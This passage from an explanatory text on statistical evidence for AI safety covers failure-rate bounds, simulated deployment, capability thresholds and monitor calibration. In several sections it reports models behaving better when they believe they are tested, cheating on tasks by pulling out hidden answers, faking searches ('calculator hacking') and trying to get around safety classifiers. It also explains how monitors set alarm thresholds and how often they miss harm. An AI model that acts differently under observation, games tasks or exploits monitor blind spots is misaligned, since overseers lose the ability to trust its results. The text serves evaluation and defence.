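One linking assumption that would give a bound is a limit on how far the mix of requests can shift. If no kind of request is more than c times as common in use as in the test, then

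failure rate in use ≤ c × failure rate in the test

Suppose 10% of the testers' prompts are in languages other than English, but 40% of real requests are. Then c is 4, and the developer's bound rises from 0.11% to about 0.44%, or 44,000 failures a day. If the test leaves out some kind of request, no finite c is large enough, and the developer has to assume that every such request could fail. If these requests make up 2% of uses, the bound is about 2.1%, and collecting more clean responses on the rest can't bring it below 2%.

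Kaur also measured how much benchmark prompts resemble real ones. She compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. She used two measures of similarity, one based on word frequencies and the other on a neural network that gives similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings. The benchmark prompts scored 0.18 to 0.19 against each other and only about 0.055 against the real queries.

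The result isn't surprising, since few people ask a chatbot for bomb instructions. It also covers only ordinary use. Kaur acknowledges that the benchmarks could differ greatly from ordinary traffic and still resemble what real attackers send, as their designers intended. She knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would show whether they do. A similarity score also can't be converted into a value of c, because two requests can share few words and be equally likely to cause a failure.

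#### Reweighting

A developer who knows the mix of real requests can reweight the test results by multiplying each one by its request type's share of real use and dividing by that type's share of the test. This is importance sampling again, applied to requests instead of responses. When the test has produced a fair number of failures, reweighting corrects the estimate but makes it less precise. In the language example, the effective sample size falls by about half.

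Reweighting helps much less when a test finds no failures. Reweighting zero failures still gives zero, and the bound rises fourfold rather than twofold because it has to allow for the possibility that all the model's failures are in the languages the testers neglected. Writing more prompts in those languages would be a better use of the developer's time.

### Models that recognise a test

Even when test prompts match real requests in subject and language, the results can be misleading if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Researchers call such detection "evaluation awareness."

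*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reasoned about being tested or overseen, both in alignment tests and in real conversations. One group of tests was a suite for scheming that OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research introduced in September 2025, and the other gave the model opportunities to cheat on its tasks. The model's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of test samples, depending on the group, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how somebody might grade or oversee it in 62% to 76% of test samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

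They also gave full transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test. It answered yes for at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests, and for 5.4% of real conversations. Recognising a test is easier when asked about it, so 98.9% probably overstates how often the model thought of a test unprompted. Counting how often the model writes that it may be in a test probably understates this, because a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5, one of its 2026 models, does not always put its awareness into words.

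Newer figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its published document on the model's safety, as quoted in cheema's (2026) forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activations to look for cases in which the model treated a situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. A judge model found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema objects, the percentage is hard to use without an estimate of how the model's choices changed, and the card offers little or nothing of that kind.

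#### Better or worse behaviour in tests

Models may behave better when they think someone is checking. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment that found this in one task designed to tempt a model into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when an added line said the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative.

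The effect also varies between models in more systematic work. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* reports an experiment in which ten mostly older models had to choose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. When told that somebody might monitor their answers, they followed the rule more often, by an average of about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model.

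Models can also do worse in a test than in deployment. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six models respect warnings. The study compared their behaviour in a test with their behaviour in similar situations in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. How the models interpreted the test's purpose seems to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they identified it correctly, but in only 22.8% where they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so some of the gap may have other causes.

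A developer can't assume, then, that awareness always makes test results too favourable, but an upper bound has to allow for it. In the worst case, the model fails only when it believes a request is real, and only the responses it gave in that belief are evidence about real use. If it treated a share a of the prompts as tests, then

bound for real use = bound from the test / (1 − a)

If the model recognised 90% of the prompts as tests (a = 90%), the developer's bound of 0.11% rises to 1.1%, and if it recognised all of them, there is no bound. Estimating a is difficult because awareness is not always visible. A guarantee about tested behaviour also does not cover behaviour that changes after the test.

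### Testing on samples of real traffic

The most direct way to make test prompts representative is to take them from real use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take users' conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next response. Graders look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of responses with each kind is the forecast for the new model. After release, the same graders examine real responses, so anyone with the results can check the forecasts.

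The method also reduces evaluation awareness. On all three measures, GPT-5.2's rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

Williams and colleagues tested this method on releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For nine kinds of disallowed content, they also compared the method with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused failures in the past. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the usual test seven times. Difficult prompts may therefore be good for finding failures but little better than chance at predicting whether those failures will become more common.

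For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay where it was for the previous model was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate mainly where rates had changed by at least half, in 8 of 11 categories. Developers most need to know about these cases but can't identify them in advance. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also not strictly made before release, because the researchers improved their method after the model came out, though before they looked at the results from real use.

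The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. For a service that produces 10 million responses a day, the forecast would be 170 cases a day and the real number 3,520. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and the real software environment. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The choice of prompts, which gets most of the attention in discussions of realism, was therefore a smaller problem here than the environment.

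The environment is hardest to copy for agents, which read files, run programs and send requests over a network. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools' replies. At first, a model asked to tell real runs from simulated ones mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the second model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool replies and read-only network services.

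#### What the sample leaves out

Even real traffic provides only a sample of past conversations. This sample excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Somebody planning a cyberattack might well prefer a temporary chat. New abilities also attract new kinds of requests that past conversations don't contain.

Rare failures also remain difficult to measure. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, but this correction brings back the uneven weights of importance sampling.

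Outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is surprisingly good for such old conversations, but they came from users of OpenAI's models, so forecasts for other companies' models may be less accurate.

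### Staged release

A developer can also collect evidence from real use by releasing the model to a small group first. In the running example, suppose 1% of the expected traffic goes to the new model for 30 days, which is 3 million uses. If the grader checks every response and finds no failures, the rule of three and the grader's 80% sensitivity give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.000125%. At full scale, this allows up to 12 or 13 failures a day instead of 11,000. The calculation assumes that the uses are independent and that the early users are representative of the later ones.

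Staged deployment gathers evidence by exposing people to the risk. The original 0.11% bound allows up to 110 failures a day during the trial. A clean stage never justifies a large next step by itself. Even with perfect grading, a stage of n clean uses allows three expected failures in the next n uses, or 30 if the next stage is ten times as large. This may be acceptable if a failure is an embarrassing answer, but if it could kill many people, a developer would want other evidence before the first stage.

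Many developers first release a model to their own staff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes monitoring of the model's internal use. The monitors caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain improper access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. They found no cases of sandbagging, malicious action or evasion of oversight. To calculate an upper bound on the rate of these behaviors, a reader needs to know how many completions the monitors checked and what share of such cases they would have missed. Even then, the bound would apply to use by employees, who have little reason to attack their own company's model.

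Attackers may not be among the early users, or may wait until the model is widely available. A first stage of release without incidents is therefore better evidence about accidents in ordinary use than about deliberate misuse.

#### What 700,000 real responses can exclude

Williams and colleagues show how to state evidence from deployment carefully. After the release of GPT-5.4, they searched about 700,000 sampled items of real traffic for new kinds of misalignment and found none. The rule of three would bound the rate at 0.0004%, but that requires the search to detect even a single case. They assumed only that it would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds at once, so they held the chance of missing each one to 0.5%.

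The chance of seeing fewer than ten cases then falls to 0.5% only when the expected number is about 20. Twenty in 700,000 is about 0.003%, seven times the simple bound. In a service with 10 million uses a day, a new kind of misbehaviour just below that rate could occur nearly 300 times a day.

The assumption that the search never misses a kind of behaviour with ten cases has little support so far. The main evidence is a retrospective test on simulated conversations, in which the same procedure would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. Calculator hacking was fairly common, and the search might miss a subtler behaviour.

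### Retesting after a change

All this evidence concerns one version of a system. Williams and colleagues measured failure rates in real use across four successive models and found that some rates changed substantially. The table gives failures per 100,000 responses.

| Kind of content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
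| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The extremism rate rose about 18-fold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, though the cases were so few that chance may explain part of the rise. The rate for hate more than tripled, while the rate for violent wrongdoing fell by almost half. A developer who applied GPT-5's bounds to GPT-5.1 would have overestimated some risks and greatly underestimated others.

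The rates also change while the same model is in service. For the typical category, the rate varied more during a single model's time in service than between one model and the next. The cause is unclear, because OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions and other settings during these periods, and users' requests may have changed too. Williams and colleagues conclude that forecasts should probably use the most recent traffic available.

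A new tool can matter as much as a new model. Calculator hacking, for example, is impossible without a browser. OpenAI says the simulation method can assess risk before both internal deployment and public release, so it is practical to repeat the test at each step. Old results can still inform a prior for the new system, but they don't count as trials of it. If the developer in the running example lets its model run code after the 30-day trial, the 3 million clean uses came from a model that couldn't run code, and the count for the new system starts at zero.

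## Deciding whether a dangerous-capability threshold has been crossed

The developer in the running example wants to let its model run code, but must first find out whether the model can break into computer systems by itself. The developer will add stronger safeguards if the model can complete more than 20% of one class of break-in tasks. It gives the model 50 of these tasks, with one attempt at each, and the model completes six.

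The observed rate is 12%, well below the 20% threshold. But the exact one-sided 95% limits on the true rate are 5.4% and 22.3%, so the true rate could still be 20%. A model with a true rate of 20% would complete six tasks or fewer about one time in ten.

Real frameworks usually define such thresholds in words. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

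### Two burdens of proof

A developer can insist that danger be shown, and add safeguards only if the lower confidence limit is above the threshold. Or it can insist that safety be shown, and add safeguards unless the upper limit is below the threshold. For 50 tasks and a threshold of 20%, the two policies work out as follows:

| Tasks completed | If danger must be shown | If safety must be shown |
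|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | No new safeguards | No new safeguards |
| 6 to 15 | No new safeguards | Safeguards |
| 16 or more | Safeguards | Safeguards |

Six successes are just enough to make the policies disagree. With five, the upper limit would have been 19.9%.

Each policy limits one kind of error to 5% but does not limit the other. If danger must be shown, a model with a true success rate of 30% goes without safeguards 57% of the time. If safety must be shown, a model with a true rate of 10% gets unnecessary safeguards 38% of the time. A larger test reduces both errors. With 12 successes in 100 tasks, the observed rate would still be 12%, but the upper limit would fall to about 19%, and both policies would lead to the same decision.

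The policies also give developers different incentives for testing. Suppose the developer had tried only five tasks. If danger must be shown, the model would have to succeed on at least four of them before safeguards were required, and a model that succeeds half the time would do so less than one time in five. A developer who would rather not find anything can therefore run a small test. If safety must be shown, a five-task test is useless, because the upper limit on the model's success rate is 45% even if it fails all five.

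### What the costs imply

Kaur derives the decision from the costs of the two errors. Let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a harmless one. Releasing is then the cheaper choice, on average, if

probability of danger × L ≤ probability of no danger

In other words, the odds of danger must be no higher than 1/L. Since the odds after a test are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the rule becomes

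release if likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

Suppose the developer began by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally probable. Four fifths of those rates are above the 20% threshold, so the prior odds of danger were 4 to 1. After six successes in 50 tasks, the probability that the true rate is above the threshold falls to 9.2%, or odds of about 1 to 10. Releasing the model without new safeguards then makes sense only if a dangerous release is less than about ten times as bad as a needless delay. If the developer had started from even odds, with its belief spread evenly on each side of the threshold, the same result would justify release if a dangerous release were up to about 39 times as bad as a needless delay.

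The usual 95% confidence level also implies a judgment about how bad each error is. Waiting for a 95% probability of danger before delaying a release is right only if a needless delay is 19 times as bad as a dangerous release. Waiting for a 95% probability of safety before releasing is right if the ratio is reversed. A confidence level is not a probability, so these ratios apply only roughly to rules that require 95% confidence, but it is hard to think of a catastrophic risk for which the first ratio would be reasonable. OpenAI's framework, for example, covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

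Testing requires many more prompts when a regulator considers an unsafe deployment much worse than a delay. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and regards an unsafe deployment as 100 times as bad as a delay, which requires a likelihood ratio of 0.01. A test with no failures then needs 915 prompts to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from half that rate, 9,204 for a rate of 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

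Kaur's rule considers only release and delay. A developer can often add a safeguard instead, which is usually less of a burden than a delay. This makes L larger, so the developer should act on weaker evidence. Safeguards still use resources, though. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored, and reports that stricter security brought great cost and delays to research.

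### Margins for what a test misses

The limits of 5.4% and 22.3% account for chance but not for imperfect elicitation, in which testers fail to draw out what the model can do and a dangerous model looks weaker than it is. If better prompts or tools turned one in ten failed tasks into successes, the estimate in the example would rise from 12% to 20.8% and the upper limit from 22% to 30%. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability. For a model that may be underperforming on purpose, it suggests using a conservative upper bound on how well the model would have done otherwise.

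The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much elicitation can affect a model's results. A model allowed to use more tokens can work on a task for longer. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic model was still improving at the largest budget AISI tried, 100 million tokens. AISI caps its standard set of shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that results remain comparable over time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always completed five of the six longest tasks under that cap and all six without it.

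Models also improve between tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks this with a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes with a given reliability. A developer who wants to act before a model reaches a dangerous horizon can set a lower warning level:

warning level = threshold / (elicitation factor × 2^(months between tests / doubling time))

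Suppose the threshold is eight-hour tasks and the developer tests every six months. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months, which gives a warning level of 4.8 hours. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, which lowers the warning level to 3.3 hours. If better elicitation could lengthen the horizon by half, the level drops to 2.2 hours. Two models released after February exceeded even the faster trend, so a developer who had relied on either estimate would have set the warning level too high. AISI says its fitted curve is not a prediction.

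METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, has allowed for further progress in its conclusions. After testing GPT-5, it judged that both the model and further incremental development of similar models were unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or through models that copy themselves and escape control. It later found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a 50% time horizon estimated at between 75 and 350 minutes, fell within that allowance. This approach avoids starting again with every release, but someone still has to decide which improvements count as incremental.

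In the running example, the upper limit is above 20% even without any added margin, and a small elicitation gap would raise the estimate itself above 20%. The developer therefore treats the threshold as possibly crossed and will not let the model run code without a monitor.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show "no added risk"

Some thresholds concern how much a model adds to what people can already do. In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. The natural test is an experiment that compares a group with the model to a group without it. A result with no significant difference does not establish that the model adds no risk.

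Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public experiment of this kind. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

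The difference is far from significant (P = 0.759). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

A nonsignificant result is weak evidence against an effect if the test had little power to detect it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate they saw without AI, their experiment had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of a novice's odds of success. A nonsignificant result therefore had a 64% chance of occurring if AI doubled the odds, and about a 95% chance if AI made no difference. The likelihood ratio for a doubling versus no effect is 0.64/0.95, or about 0.67, so the result lowers the odds of a doubling relative to no effect by only about a third.

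They had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. For a one-sided test at 5% with 80% power, the approximate size of each group is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Detecting a doubling of the odds from 6.6% takes about 315 people in each group, four times as many as took part. The same formula reproduces Kaur's figure of about 3,679 prompts per model for detecting a halving of a 1% failure rate (4,670 for a two-sided test). A developer who runs 500 prompts on each of two models and reports no significant difference has shown very little.

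#### Non-inferiority

Medical researchers normally use a non-inferiority test to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. They first choose a margin, the largest increase in harm they would accept. They then assume that the increase is at least that large, and reject this assumption only if the upper confidence limit for the increase falls below the margin. Because the researcher has to show safety, a small or careless experiment fails instead of passing.

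Suppose a regulator could accept a model that makes novices up to twice as likely to succeed. The biology experiment doesn't show that the model meets this standard, because the upper limit of its two-sided interval is 2.62. A one-sided 95% limit would be roughly 2.2, which is also too high. If AI truly made no difference, an experiment would need about 360 people in each group to have 80% power to show that the model meets the standard. If the regulator could accept novices being up to three times as likely to succeed, the existing experiment would be enough.

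The result therefore depends on the margin, which the regulator has to choose before seeing the data, by asking how many additional capable novices would be too many. Hong and colleagues had no such margin because they were testing whether AI helps, not whether it is harmless, and anyone who chooses a margin of three now already knows that the result will pass.

#### A second look at the same data

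After the main result, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together, including those where success was more common, such as keeping cells alive. For a typical task, they estimated that AI makes success 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked.

The same experiment therefore found "no significant difference" on its main measure and "probably some help" on a more sensitive one. The second finding calls for some caution because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and because it assumes that AI's effects on the different tasks are similar. Still, it is a better guide to the risk than the count of nine successes among 153 people, and it is not evidence that the effect is zero.

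Both margins from the previous part also apply here. Two fifths of the people with AI access never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, so better-trained users might have got more help. The models are also now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

Long tests of AI agents are expensive, so the samples are often tiny. AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in three of ten attempts. In May it reported that a newer version of the model completed it in six of ten.

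The exact two-sided 95% intervals are 7% to 65% for three successes in ten attempts and 26% to 88% for six. If both versions had the same true success rate and nine successes in total, the newer version would get at least six of them by chance about 18% of the time. By the formula above, distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 60% rate takes about 31 attempts per version.

Other evidence suggests the improvement was real. The newer version also succeeded in three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had completed before.

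How much the wide intervals matter depends on the threshold. If the threshold is being able to carry out such an attack at all, three successes show that the model has crossed it. If the threshold is succeeding more than half the time, neither result establishes whether it has been crossed, so a developer who must show safety would have to add safeguards in both cases.

The intervals also don't account for differences between the simulation and a real attack. AISI's networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the model's success rate against a well-defended company could be much lower. But the test also limited the model's token budget, and an attacker who used more tokens could succeed more often.

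### When scoring matters more than sampling

METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that the model cheated more than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
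|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | METR gives none |

Changing the scoring rule moves the estimate by a factor of at least 24, while the 95% confidence interval under METR's usual method spans a factor of eight (5 to 40 hours, with an estimate of 11.3). A reader who saw only that estimate and interval would greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

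When a model cheats on a task, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly, so none of the three ways of scoring it is obviously right. Counting cheating attempts as failures gives a low estimate of the model's time horizon, and counting them as successes gives a high one. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. The high estimate is the relevant one for a developer who must show that a model is safe, but it is far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

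METR called none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This conclusion may well be correct, but readers can't check it from the time horizons.

### From "cannot rule out" to "critical"

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

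In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The evidence was a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. OpenAI nevertheless paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use in which Astra could act through software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

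This decision followed the policy that safety must be shown, and it went further than the framework's own trigger requires. Under the framework, OpenAI should start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, but a developer may be unable to rule out something it considers unlikely. The response was still partial. The framework's guideline for a model that has reached the Critical level is to halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, but in August some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls.

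On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it took over a well-protected browser and then ran commands on the computer itself. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

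By September, OpenAI had evidence that would have satisfied even a developer who required danger to be shown before adding controls. But such a developer could have continued work on Astra without the new controls for those 25 days. OpenAI also did not base its decision on a confidence limit. The framework's definition gives no number for "many" systems, and OpenAI makes the final determination by weighing all the evidence.

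OpenAI released the model even though it had crossed the threshold. The company judged that its new safeguards reduced the risk enough, and published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later.

The next determinations came in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both meet the Critical level for cyberattacks. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public at the High level for AI self-improvement, which Sol does not reach.

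OpenAI rated both models High in biology. The blog's author doubts that they are Critical but is not confident that they aren't. If OpenAI were equally unsure, its August standard would call for Critical-level precautions in biology as well.

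## Setting the alarm threshold of a safety monitor

The developer in the running example has decided to let its model run code only with a monitor. The monitor scores each use by how dangerous it looks and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold. With a lower threshold, it catches more harmful uses but also flags more harmless ones.

Suppose one use in a million is harmful, or 10 a day. This is close to the 12 or 13 failures a day that the clean 30-day trial allowed before the model could run code. Suppose also that the scores of harmless and harmful uses follow two bell curves of equal width, with their peaks about 4.4 standard deviations apart. The developer can then choose between thresholds such as these:

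| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Miss rate | Harmful uses missed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10% | 1 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 26% | 2.6 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 46% | 4.6 |

### Why most alarms are false

At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor catches nine of the day's ten harmful uses and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is real.

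The monitor catches 90% of harmful uses and wrongly flags only one harmless use in a thousand. An alarm is strong evidence of harm because it is 900 times as likely for a harmful use as for a harmless one. It multiplies the odds of harm by 900, but those odds were one to a million before the alarm, so they are still only about one to 1,100 after it. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million, with the monitor still catching 90% of harmful uses.

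Overall accuracy doesn't help in choosing a threshold. A monitor that never raises an alarm classifies 99.9999% of uses correctly but misses every harmful one. The developer therefore has to measure the miss rate on harmful uses and the false alarm rate on harmless uses separately.

### Choosing a threshold from labelled cases

A real developer doesn't know the shape of the two curves. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, sets a threshold without that knowledge. To control the miss rate, the developer collects n harmful cases that played no part in building the monitor, known as calibration cases, and scores them. Each case has a loss of 1 if the monitor misses it and 0 if the monitor catches it. The developer then picks the highest threshold at which

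(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target miss rate

Suppose the developer has 99 harmful calibration cases and a target miss rate of 10%. Nine misses give (9 + 1)/(99 + 1), or exactly 10%, so the threshold can be as high as the tenth-lowest score. The monitor then misses a new harmful case only if that case scores below the tenth-lowest calibration case, which puts it among the ten lowest of all 100 cases. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally probable, the new case is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so the chance of a miss is 10%. Exchangeability is the only condition, so the scores can have any distribution.

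Adding 1 counts the new case as a miss in advance. This makes little difference when the target is loose and there is plenty of data, but it means the formula never gives less than 1/(n + 1), even if the monitor misses no calibration cases. For a target miss rate of 0.1%, the developer needs at least 999 harmful cases, and with exactly 999 the monitor can't miss any. Allowing one miss requires at least 1,999 cases. With fewer than 999, the only safe choice is to flag everything.

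The developer can use the same formula to control the false alarm rate by applying it to harmless cases and choosing the lowest threshold that meets the target. Harmless cases are easy to find, because the service handles 999 uses in about nine seconds and almost all of them are harmless. At 10 harmful uses a day, collecting 999 harmful cases would take 100 days, and someone would have to identify each one.

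A developer can't choose both error rates with one threshold. Once the miss rate is set, the false alarm rate depends on how well the monitor's scores separate harmful uses from harmless ones.

### Control on average and control at a stated confidence

The 10% in the example is an average over all the possible sets of 99 cases the developer might have collected. Some sets contain unusually obvious cases, which push the threshold too high. The true miss rate is above 10% for 46% of possible sets, and above about 15% for one set in 20. The developer has only one set and can't tell whether it set the threshold too high.

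A stricter method controls the miss rate at a stated confidence. The developer computes an exact upper confidence bound on the miss rate at each threshold, in the same way as for a failure rate, and picks the highest threshold at which the bound is within the target. With 99 harmful cases, a target of 10% and the bell curves from the start of this example, the two methods compare as follows:

| | Control on average | Control at 95% confidence |
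|---|---|---|
| Misses allowed among the 99 cases | 9 | 4 |
| Average true miss rate | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that the true miss rate is above 10% | 46% | 2.5% |
| False alarms a day | About 10,000 | About 32,000 |
| Harmful cases needed for a target of 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

If the monitor catches every one of 999 harmful cases, there is still a 37% chance that its true miss rate is above 0.1%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 2,995 cases, which is also the number of failure-free trials needed to bound a failure rate at 0.1%.

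Control on average is reasonable for a developer who recalibrates often, because thresholds set too high and thresholds set too low partly cancel out over time. It is harder to defend when the developer sets the threshold once and relies on it to stop a catastrophe.

### How the methods perform on real scores

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested both methods on monitors that check a language model's output during generation. A second model scores each step for safety, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a threshold. They calibrated the threshold to limit false alarms and compared the resulting monitor with two versions of e-valuator, a more elaborate monitor that accumulates evidence across steps.

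In one experiment, the monitors had to catch wrong solutions to maths problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B, a small open model, solved 26%. The other experiments used conversations in which people had tried to get harmful answers. The calibrated thresholds kept to their false alarm targets throughout. One version of e-valuator exceeded its false alarm targets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. Its guarantee assumes the developer knows how scores behave in good and bad solutions, but in practice this has to be estimated from data, which may explain the excess. On the maths problems, the e-valuator monitors caught more wrong solutions than the simple thresholds, but later. The simple thresholds raised the alarm about halfway through.

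The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of method. The monitors caught nearly all of one set of harmful answers using a scorer trained for the task, but fewer than 80% of another set using Llama Guard, a general-purpose scorer. Schirmer and colleagues also tried using the probabilities Mistral assigned to its own words as scores, which needs almost no extra computation. At a false alarm rate near 30%, this caught about half of the wrong solutions, while the dedicated scorer caught over 90%.

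Schirmer and colleagues list target false alarm rates from 5% to 50% for this last experiment. Even 5% would mean 500,000 false alarms a day in the running example, so the results don't show how well the methods work at the low rates a large service needs. They also calibrated the miss rate on the maths problems. The miss rate stayed at its target, but low miss rates came with high false alarm rates.

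#### Where simpler calibration missed its target

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) aimed for a lower false alarm rate, 1%, in a system that flags phishing and spam emails. They took scores from BERT, a small language model they trained for the task, and from two general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. They set one threshold by finding the point that gave 1% false alarms on an ordinary validation set, and another by conformal calibration on 2,000 separate legitimate emails.

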